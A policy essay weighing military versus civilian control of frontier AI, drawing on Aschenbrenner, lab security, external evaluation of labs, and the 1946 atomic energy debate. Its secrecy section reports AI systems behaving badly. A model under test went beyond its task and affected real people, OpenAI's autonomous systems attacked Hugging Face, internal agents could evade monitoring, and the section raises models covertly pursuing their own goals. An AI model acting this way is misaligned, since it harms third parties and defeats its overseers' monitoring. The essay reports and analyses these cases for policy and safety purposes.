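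The US government has invoked the Manhattan Project more readily than it has copied its organization. Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission calls the program "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as quoted in CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?*, but its declared purpose is to speed up scientific discovery. The Pentagon still plans to buy AI. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, quotes the defense secretary's January strategy, which requires that the military be able to replace AI components "at commercial velocity". That requirement makes sense only if a commercial market keeps producing new components.

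Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and a crisis could still quickly bring about the rest of his forecast. He compares it to the pandemic response of March 2020, when the government went from doing very little to doing a great deal within weeks. So far, there is little sign of the labs merging or of appropriations on the scale he forecast.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous, militarized world Aschenbrenner predicts more likely. The commission called for a Manhattan-style program within months of his essay, though that alone doesn't show that he influenced it. Even a correct forecast would not settle whether the government should take over AI development, or which part of the government should do it.

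### Public authority

A few executives now make decisions about AI that could affect everyone, and no voter can remove them. Aschenbrenner asks his readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, he argues, and would not need the staff's cooperation if AI had replaced most of them. He has no faith in the labs' own safeguards either, since their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". (He probably means OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back.)

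An army operates under a constitution, laws, courts and elected leaders. Aschenbrenner points out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but institutions and habits prevent this, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. Americans rely on these safeguards, rather than on private companies with rival arsenals, to keep the nuclear arsenal in check, and he concludes that superintelligence belongs under the same chain of command.

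The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits was narrower. Toh and Mullins quote Emil Michael as concluding that one private company cannot set the rules and policies of the US military. Many opponents of military control of AI would agree, and this principle does not entitle the armed forces to direct the training of models that everyone else uses too.

Spencer Ackerman argues for public authority from the left. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. He objects that the companies are helping to write their own rules, and cites a draft bill backed by Anthropic. By his account, regulators would block a model's release under the bill only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. In his follow-up, he calls ownership "a sovereignty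 question" and says the companies' owners should get no compensation.

Armed forces usually hold a country's weapons of mass destruction, but he could accept the Pentagon as the holder of AI only by dropping his complaint about the industry's place in the security state. However, he wants to seize the companies using the Defense Production Act, which works through the president, so a seizure could easily put them under the officials he distrusts.

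This difficulty extends well beyond Ackerman, because executive control is not the same as public control. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how presidents of both parties have turned a wartime mobilization law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Michael's threat to use export controls against uncooperative AI companies fits this pattern. Voters elected the president, but neither they nor Congress decided what the companies must cooperate with.

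The nuclear comparison is also less reassuring than Aschenbrenner suggests. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, agrees that heads of AI labs make momentous decisions alone, but adds that the US president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have introduced legislation to restrict it, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch. If the same chain of command controlled frontier AI, an elected president would replace several unelected lab heads but would still decide alone.

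Aschenbrenner's best answer is that elections, impeachment and lawsuits constrain a president far more than anything constrains the head of a lab. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, thinks this should not happen again, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's senior officials. These proposals are sensible, but they rely on a Congress that is ready to supervise the work. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, considers Congress unprepared and far from agreement with the president about the government's role. The courts give some protection, as Anthropic's victory in California showed, but the D.C. Circuit majority deferred heavily to the defense secretary's judgment about security.

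Public authority is therefore a good reason to put AI companies under law, but not a reason to prefer the military to a civilian agency, which would answer to the same president, Congress and courts. An armed service has a stricter habit of obedience, which helps when orders are lawful and wise but also removes some of the resistance to orders that are unlawful or unwise.

### Ending the race between companies

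Competing labs have an incentive to release new models quickly and skimp on safety work, because a lab that waits may lose customers and investors to its rivals. A single commander over all the labs could remove that incentive. The commander could also order them all to halt, whereas a lab that stopped alone would only fall behind. Aschenbrenner describes a moment when tests of a model's alignment give ambiguous results and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He doubts that regulators could manage such a period, since they take years to set standards and the situation might change every week.

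The research group Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much (*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, 2024). Teams inside one project can also race each other. In a military project they might belong to different armed services, which already compete for budgets and missions.

Regulation could have some of the same effect while leaving the companies separate, for example by requiring every lab to meet the same safety conditions before a large training run. After the failures in Congress this September, an advocate of military control could fairly reply that Congress won't pass such rules. But Aschenbrenner's project would also need Congress to appropriate the money, and a legislature willing to spend trillions on a merged lab could presumably pass a licensing law.

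Competition can also improve safety. Rival labs examine each other's models, publish safety research to look more responsible and, where customers can tell the difference, try to sell safer products. A single project would lose most of these benefits. If the military ran it, commanders would still demand systems that work as expected, but no domestic rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its mistakes.

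The commander might not actually order the halt. Pooling the country's compute might lengthen its lead over China and so give it more time to pause, but Forethought points out that a project created to beat China would be politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, and that China might speed up in response. The Pentagon's recent position supports the worry that stopping would be hard. In September it refused to slow AI development, despite warnings from the industry and criticism in Congress, on the grounds that a slower pace would let America's adversaries gain ground, according to the Hungarian daily Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026).

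That same month, two of the supposedly trapped companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to slow down, as Lau and colleagues report. A voluntary pause is fragile because either company can end it when a rival pulls ahead. A general's order would be more dependable once given. But in the one recent case where both faced the question, the companies were more willing to pause than the military was. The coordination argument works only if the commander wants to coordinate for safety, and a military always has a reason to keep going because its job is to stay ahead of foreign armies.

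Forethought's best guess is that centralizing AI development would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it considers the question very uncertain. Its assessment covers a single project in general, not a military one in particular. A halt to development seems less likely under a military than under a civilian body with a safety mandate.

### Could an army do it well?

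Even a commander with the right priorities would need a capable organization. Aschenbrenner concedes that a government project might be incompetent, and his account of the atomic bomb project illustrates the risk. After Einstein's 1939 letter, officials set up a committee that achieved little at first. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. The committee initially ignored a 1941 British report that concluded a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought official slowness delayed the project by at least a year.

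Kwon and Jensen recount how General Leslie Groves and the Army Corps of Engineers built what amounted to cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years. Frontier AI needs a lot of land, power, construction and guards, and militaries are good at providing them. The two also argue that AI now advances mainly through refinement of known methods, better data and more chips. If that is right, an army's strengths matter more than its critics allow. Yet they conclude that AI depends less on secluded scientists and more on a larger network of firms, which is a reason for the Army to support companies and leave the research to them.

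Research itself is harder to command. Frey (2025) finds in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that Soviet planners could manage standardized operations but struggled when technology was uncertain, partly because they had no benchmarks for judging factories' performance. An army that ran the country's only frontier lab would have a similar problem. If its researchers spent a year on a poor idea, the general in charge would have no domestic competitor's results to compare with theirs. Foreign models would allow some comparison, but late, and only if their developers released them.

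Adam Thierer makes the broader case against state ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try and fail, whereas officials protect existing structures and favor companies with political connections. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago, and a planner would probably not have picked them. He also cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Thierer draws most of his examples from civilian regulation of airlines, broadcasting and telecommunications, so they are weak evidence of how well a defense laboratory would perform. His point about variety still applies to a single military project, which would reduce it as much as any arrangement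 could.

Staffing would be a further problem. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to accept severe vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave, to keep out spies. Some would accept this out of duty, as he says he would, but others could move to a university, a startup outside the project or another country. A project with a few hundred core researchers could not easily spare them. His Boeing-style arrangement might keep private salaries and managers, which would help with recruitment, but it would not restore competition between labs, because his plan merges them.

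## Secrecy: protection from theft and loss of outside checks

A military can keep frontier AI more secret than a private company can. That secrecy makes the models harder for foreign spies to steal, which is one of the main reasons people give for a government takeover. It also makes the models harder for outside researchers to examine, and in 2026 such researchers found serious problems in the private labs' models and safeguards. Anyone who argues for military control on security grounds therefore has to show that the added protection from theft outweighs the harm from leaving such problems hidden.

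### How thieves get at a model

A thief can take a model's weights or a lab's algorithmic secrets, which are the methods that let the lab train a better model with the same compute. The methods help the thief build new models, whereas the weights provide only one model, which becomes outdated.

The most alarming public account of the labs' security comes from Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. They conclude that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has sources or access inside them.

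Insiders can often steal most easily because they already have access. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms. Harris and Harris write that many researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese Communist Party uses family and financial ties to mainland China to recruit sources, including US citizens.

Thieves can also tamper with equipment before a lab installs it. American data centers rely on Chinese factories for key components, and a manufacturer could alter many of them for surveillance or sabotage. Moving that production to the United States would take years, so a military project that started now would have to buy much of the same equipment.

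Outside hackers have sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and Chinese state hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that opened encrypted data on its cloud servers. Spies can also learn details of the models inside a data center from its power use and electromagnetic emissions, without entering any system.

Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said colleagues joked that theirs was "the leading Chinese AI lab". These sources are anonymous, and none of the public cases in the study is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, so the published evidence doesn't justify "almost certainly". But a lab might never notice a skilled theft, and might not announce one it did notice. Harris and Harris also report that most labs had improved their security somewhat since 2024, though not enough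 to stop the Chinese state.

One former OpenAI researcher guessed that progress was slow because of the penalties the company's leaders expected. He thought they understood the danger but expected the government to punish poor security lightly at most, whereas falling behind in the race would mean losing everything they wanted. If he is right, the labs will not fix the problem unless someone makes them.

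Labs must now also guard against their own AI agents, which work inside company systems much as employees do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the security of its weights among the barriers meant to contain its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, reported in October 2026 that two researchers had found several ways for OpenAI's internal agents to avoid monitoring. An agent that can avoid monitoring could help someone steal the weights, or copy them itself.

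### What military security adds

RAND's work on model security sets out five levels of protection. The lowest keeps out amateur hackers, and the highest, SL5, is meant to withstand the best intelligence services. These services can put more than 1,000 people on one operation for years, and might recruit an employee, alter a shipment of chips and attack the network at the same time. Sella Nevo, who led that work, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that a project would need SL5 only if it was so strategically important that the country could not accept a breach by such a service.

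Armed forces and intelligence agencies have long experience protecting secrets from theft. They keep secret work on computers with no outside connection, in guarded buildings where nobody may carry a phone, and they let each person see only part of it. They investigate staff before hiring them and watch them afterwards. Because its background checks had failed to stop Edward Snowden from leaking its secrets, the NSA began to monitor staff for unusual behavior and to require two authorized people to approve sensitive actions.

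A company can pay for walls and guards, but on its own it can't run government background checks or draw on spy agencies' knowledge of who is attacking it. It can get this help without coming under military command. Defense contractors already employ cleared staff in guarded buildings, under rules that the government sets and checks they follow.

Clearances would make a military project even harder to staff. A standard government background check can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China. Nevo thinks the strictest rules need to apply only to the small groups that work directly on the full weights, which would make the problem more manageable.

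Guarding a model cannot protect it completely once many people can use it. Nevo says there is currently no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. The military would get the full benefit of its security only if it kept the model off public networks, which would cut off most civilian users and outside testers.

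### A worked example

Merging the labs would leave thieves with fewer targets. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of being robbed over some period. The chance that at least one is robbed is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If a single project had the same risk as each lab, that chance would fall to 10%. But the project would also be a more valuable target, and if the attacks it drew raised its risk to 41%, merging would not reduce the chance of a theft.

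The percentages are purely illustrative, and the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption about the five labs | Chance that at least one is robbed |
|---|---|
| 10% risk each, independent | 41% |
| 10% each, but a shared supplier creates a 5% chance that all five are robbed together | 28% |
| 10% each, and either all are robbed or none | 10% |
| One weak lab at 30%, the others at 5% | 43% |
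| Better security cuts each lab's risk to 5%, independent | 23% |
| Better security cuts each lab's risk to 2%, independent | 10% |

Real labs share some of the same risks of theft. They buy the same chips, use some of the same cloud providers and hire one another's staff, so one compromised supplier might expose them all. The more their risks overlap, the less a merger can reduce the chance of a theft. If a theft would hit either all the labs or none, a single project with a 10% risk is no safer than five labs with a 10% risk each.

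The example also treats every theft as equally harmful. A state that wants the best model gains little by stealing from the fifth-best lab, so the relevant risk from such a state may be closer to the leader's 10% than to 41%. A terrorist group might settle for a model from any of the five labs. Forethought therefore thinks that centralizing is more likely to keep dangerous models from spreading to weaker groups than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

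Military security would make each attack less likely to succeed. If each serious attempt on the military project had a 2% chance of success, the project's risk would reach 41% after about 26 independent attempts (1 − 0.98^26). If the 10% in the original example is the chance of success for one attempt on each lab, cutting that chance to a fifth can offset roughly five times as many attacks. Nobody knows how many attacks a military project would attract. A rival would have reason to treat it as a weapons program, and might try to sabotage it as well as steal from it. Forethought adds that the attacks might begin earlier, before the defenses were ready, and that a very large project would have more people and buildings to protect.

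The last two rows of the table show what the government could do without merging the labs. If it provided or required security good enough to cut each lab's risk to 2%, the five together would be about as safe as a single project with a 10% risk. The five labs might not all reach that standard. But advocates should compare a well-guarded military project with labs that receive the same help, and they often compare it with today's labs instead.

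### The case against training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects whoever first builds AGI to hide it by default for some months. Only the leaders, the security staff and a few internal teams would know what the newest systems could do, so a few dozen people would have to judge whether those systems were trustworthy.

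He thinks the few people in charge would probably misjudge the risks. SpaceX understood the physics of its Starship rocket and simulated each flight in detail, yet its early launches kept ending in explosions. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training, and they can't reliably measure those goals afterwards. Those in charge would also want to believe they had not taken a terrible risk. With more outsiders looking, someone would be more likely to spot the mistake.

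Secrecy would also concentrate power. Only the company's leaders and a few people from the executive branch would read the safety reports. A president who supported the project could help suppress or discredit whistleblowers, and Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's support. The president would lack the expertise to check the safety claims himself, and would hesitate to consult many experts because any of them might leak.

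Kokotajlo describes a company that cooperates with the White House, and military control would make most of the problems he describes worse. Classification could make leaking to the press a crime rather than just a breach of contract. Security rules would keep the project's researchers from seeing one another's work. The lab's leaders would also have to take orders from officials they might have argued with while running a private company.

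Kokotajlo's remedy is radical openness. The developer would publish its capabilities and its argument that the system is safe, let its employees talk about them, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models it uses internally. The obvious objection is that this would help rivals, who would learn which lines of research work, find it easier to raise money, and perhaps distill the models. Kokotajlo answers that China will find out most of it by spying anyway. He notes that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

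Whether Kokotajlo is right depends on how well the security works. If spies get in regardless, secrecy mainly keeps the country's own citizens and legislators ignorant. If military security would keep spies out, openness does reveal something to rivals, although a published safety argument reveals much less than access to the model would. Advocates of a secret project tend to stress how badly the labs leak. That is good evidence for tighter security, but it also supports Kokotajlo's claim that China already knows much of what the public doesn't.

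Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reach similar conclusions about internal deployment, meaning the use of a model only by the organization that built it. A lab has its most capable systems before the public does, perhaps with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public versions, and it may never release some of them. Stix and colleagues are especially concerned about systems that covertly pursue their own goals. If a lab unknowingly used such a system for AI research, the system could gain access to more and more of the company's resources and influence later models. Even obedient systems could speed up research so much that their owner gained great power before anyone outside noticed.

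The paper is about companies, but it notes that many of these concerns would remain if the labs merged into a government project. Under military control, internal use might be the only use, and the organization using the model would also have weapons. Soldiers would find some faults in their daily work with the model, but they would report them up the chain of command, and nobody outside the service could check whether it had fixed them.

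### What outsiders see at private labs

Private labs keep many secrets too, but during 2026 outsiders learned a good deal about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute publicly described dangerous behavior it had found while testing Mythos 5, an American model. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

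Testing the finished model is not enough, however. This summer OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators therefore want to work inside the labs, where they can see training runs, monitoring and how the labs respond to warning signs.

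METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows why internal evidence matters. Anthropic had judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) was low in July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had seen only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but the review was published without redactions.

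In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's reports.

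The team's first results, published on November 5, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers could therefore see METR's conclusions but could not judge much of the evidence behind them.

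OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

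Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. During the six-week pilot, Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but it may not publish results about that model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

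OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four groups of evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

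Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects even the more generous arrangement. He argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the authority that the company can revoke. He is right about the authority, since METR can't stop a training run and a lab that disliked its findings could end its access. But its reports have had some effect. NPR reports that the November assessment prompted calls for new regulation, which could not have happened if only Anthropic and the government had read it.

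### What would survive classification

The access itself could continue under military control. METR's six employees could apply for clearances, as contractors' staff do, and a military project could show them more than Anthropic does because it would have no domestic competitors.

Evaluators mostly could not publish their findings under military secrecy. Companies redact reports under contract, but an evaluator who revealed classified findings could go to prison. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Evaluators would probably lose that right too, because the army might not admit that the model exists. An allied institute might still test an American model under a secret agreement, but the public would not hear about a result such as nine bad runs out of 43. In September METR's president testified to the Senate at an open hearing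 (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In a classified program he would have to testify behind closed doors, and the committee might not know whom to invite.

The loss would be smaller for models that private labs never release, because Transluce can't publish its findings about those either. If labs hold back more of their best models, the difference between private and military secrecy will shrink, unless lawmakers require the labs to let evaluators publish.

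### Cleared inspectors and duties to report

A defender of a secret project can reply that cleared insiders could do the outsiders' work. Hastings-Woodhouse has designed such a system for a centralized government project. Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability from an agreed list. The compute trigger had precedents in company rules in 2025, when OpenAI called for new tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic after a fourfold one and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for pausing, to give the leaders time to act.

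For emergencies she would adapt CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Researchers who disagreed with their superiors could use a separate dissent channel, where a representative would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve complaints as well as record them. An internal audit team would examine how the project managed its risks, and another team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

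On paper, this oversight is stronger than anything at Anthropic or OpenAI. The duties would be binding, the inspectors could see everything, and the expert board in her plan could refuse permission to train the next model. METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act.

It would be difficult to make this work in an army. In the 1979 description of CRITIC that she draws on, any official could write a message but only the NSA could send it on. The NSA is a military agency, so if the military ran the AI project, it would also control the emergency channel for complaints about that project. Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a team of a few dozen, because colleagues could guess who had raised a concern. An officer who raised one would also be questioning the judgment of the superiors his career depends on. Inspectors would need clearances from the executive branch, which could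 remove a troublesome inspector by withdrawing the clearance. Gyges sees a similar weakness in METR's position at Anthropic.

Harris and Harris also want strong oversight of a national project. They suggest mechanisms like those of the nuclear chain of command to stop any one person from using superintelligence unchecked. That is an odd model for this purpose, because the US president can order a nuclear launch alone.

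Congress could remove some of these weaknesses by law. It could employ the inspectors outside the defense department, give them the right to report directly to its committees, and require the project to publish an unclassified version of their conclusions. But the project would still have perhaps a few dozen inspectors, far fewer than the 10,000 researchers Kokotajlo wants. It could not add many more during a short race, because background checks take months or years.

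## Army or civilian commission: the atomic decision of 1946

Congress has once before had to decide by law whether the Army should keep a powerful technology it had developed in secret. In 1945 and 1946 it openly debated the control of atomic energy and chose a civilian commission. Both sides had proposed a commission, so the dispute was narrower than the story people often tell, in which civilian scientists defeated generals who wanted to keep the bomb. Within 15 years the armed forces held most of the weapons anyway.

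### The Army's project and the May–Johnson bill

The Army ran the wartime Manhattan Project through a special engineer district under General Leslie Groves, largely apart from the rest of the service. The project had plants, laboratories and offices in 13 states, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Army took formal possession of what its civilian scientists made. On July 13, 1945, Groves's deputy signed a receipt for the plutonium that Los Alamos handed over for the first test, according to the Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

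The Department of Energy writes that policymakers expected a largely civilian commission to take over from the Army after the war, and that Groves at first thought this would happen soon. On July 19, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, discussed a draft law that gave officers four of the commission's nine seats (Interim Committee, 1945). Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led the government's wartime research effort, wanted only civilians. Kenneth Royall, a brigadier general who had helped write the draft, argued for strong military representation, saying that military uses predominated and that Congress would act faster if the bill reflected that. Groves thought some members should have military experience but need not represent the services.

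The May-Johnson bill, which reached Congress on October 3, 1945, proposed a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run the daily work. Serving officers could hold both jobs and sit on the commission, so critics called it a military bill. The historian Alex Wellerstein considers that description not entirely true (*The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, 2012), but two officers working full time could easily have dominated commissioners who met only occasionally.

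Groves, Bush and Conant testified that only government control could prevent misuse. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*. Many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge found it unacceptable because they had tolerated military control of research during the war but wanted to exchange findings freely in peacetime. Under the bill, they would have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaches of security.

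Their petition also objected that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the president, and that secrecy would make them "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", as quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. This objection applies as much to a secretive civilian agency as to an army. Kokotajlo makes a similar complaint about secret AI projects today.

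The House committee had planned one day of hearings, on October 9. After protests it added a second, on October 18, at which the physicist Leo Szilard testified against the bill. The scientists formed a federation with a small office and one secretary, and won support from groups including the League of Women Voters and a major union federation. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held the bill up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

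### From the McMahon bill to the Atomic Energy Commission

On December 20 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute with full-time civilian commissioners. His supporters drew on an old American distrust of standing armies. Some feared that officers trained to give and obey orders would not respond to the public, and many scientists expected arbitrary decisions from superiors who didn't understand their work. Groves opposed the bill. His objections, listed in Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, included weak security, too small a role for the military and civilian custody of the weapons. He also thought part-time posts would attract more eminent commissioners.

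Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* recounts that the first version of the bill promised the "free dissemination of basic scientific information". After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet defector in Canada and the arrest of 22 people, Congress grew more worried about spies and replaced the promise with rules for controlling information. Vandenberg added a Military Liaison Committee, saying that no door should be closed to it. The House also wanted one military commissioner but, according to *Time*, gave way to the Senate. Truman signed the act on August 1, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947.

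The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put a commission of five civilians in charge of atomic energy but left the armed forces a good deal of influence. A military officer had to head the weapons division. The commission had to consult a military liaison committee on anything the committee considered military, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, who could take the matter to the president for a final ruling.

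Of the five powers, the Commission got ownership, command over research and production, custody, and authority over who could receive nuclear material. But the president had to approve weapons production at least once a year. He could also order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, or let the armed forces make their own. A president could therefore undo much of the civilian arrangement without asking Congress. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the act did not cover the decision to use the bomb.

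The scientists got their civilian commission, but not the openness they had wanted. Under the act, anyone who passed on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty, and the FBI had to investigate the Commission's employees. These provisions are hard to reconcile with the National WWII Museum's description of the restrictions on sharing knowledge as relaxed.

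### How the armed forces got the weapons

At first there were few bombs to have custody of. Truman was shocked when he learned in April 1947 how small the stockpile was. The country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent team to assemble them.

The military nevertheless soon asked for custody. Its best argument, in a 1948 memorandum, was for unity of command, because confusion between two masters of one function could stop either from acting in time. It also argued that troops needed to handle the weapons to trust them. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain and that inspecting them helped scientists improve the design. Wellerstein finds a further reason in the journals of David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, who feared that the military was far too eager to use the bomb.

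Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for custody of the atomic stockpile on July 21, 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Truman refused and said publicly that custody was a proper function of the civil authorities. He began to make exceptions two years later, though he never announced a change of principle.

| Date | Change in custody |
|---|---|
| June 1950 | Truman gives the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores, for training |
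| Later in 1950 | Bomb parts without cores go to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers |
| April 1951 | The military receives its first few cores, for Guam |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower supplies cores for bomb parts the military already holds |
| August 1955 | Weapons above 600 kilotons stay in Commission custody, even at military bases |
| April 1956 | Eisenhower approves automatic transfer of all finished weapons in a defense emergency |
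| February 1959 | The military gets every weapon deployed to its forces, bringing its share to about 82% |
| February 1967 | President Johnson orders the transfer of the rest |

Civilian custody had been weak even before these transfers. At one storage site around 1950, the Commission had 11 employees alongside about 500 military personnel, who did most of the inspection and maintenance. In 1956 it began to appoint the commanders of ships and bomber bases as its custodians, so a captain could hold a weapon for the Commission with none of its staff on board. By 1961 the Commission held less than a tenth of the stockpile, according to a paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. It gave up its last weapons partly to cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year.

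The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) attributes the outcome largely to the time for operational decisions, which had shrunk from hours to minutes. Wellerstein agrees that the Soviet threat mattered, but adds that later commissioners fought less hard and that weapon design changed. Early bombs had a removable core that civilians could keep separately, but the core was sealed inside later ones. He thinks designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the priority.

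The nearest equivalent in AI is the Pentagon's use of models that OpenAI runs in the cloud. There too, the division between user and custodian depends on a technical choice about where the model runs. A commander who needs a model on a submarine or a damaged network has good reason to ask for the weights, and each request may look reasonable on its own. To keep custody, a civilian AI agency would need a law that limited these exceptions, unlike the 1946 act.

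### What civilian control preserved

Wellerstein writes that people in 1946 feared military control would lead to an unreflective arms race, damage democracy and create an unpleasant atmosphere for scientists. He remarks sarcastically that civilian control prevented all of this. The civilian commission built the weapons that took the stockpile from 13 in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959. In 1949 Lilienthal saw no evidence to justify a large increase in production, but the Soviet bomb test that August strengthened the case for one, and he lost the argument.

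The stockpile could have grown even faster. General James Gavin told Congress in the mid-1950s that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. But his figure is weak evidence that the Commission restrained the armed forces, because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for a major expansion of production.

Civilian control probably mattered most in the first years. Wellerstein suspects that Truman and Lilienthal, by treating the bomb as special, helped to prevent a more casual attitude toward atomic strikes in Europe and Asia. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible because there were few bombs, the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate, and an officer who wanted to use one would have had to get it from a civilian agency first. Later, when the military held the weapons, the president still decided whether to use them, apart from some authority that Eisenhower delegated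 to commanders in advance.

The separation of designer from user has lasted much longer. A civilian department still runs the weapons laboratories, and this arrangement has not left American nuclear forces without weapons. That counts against the claim that an armed service must command the development of a technology to rely on it.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

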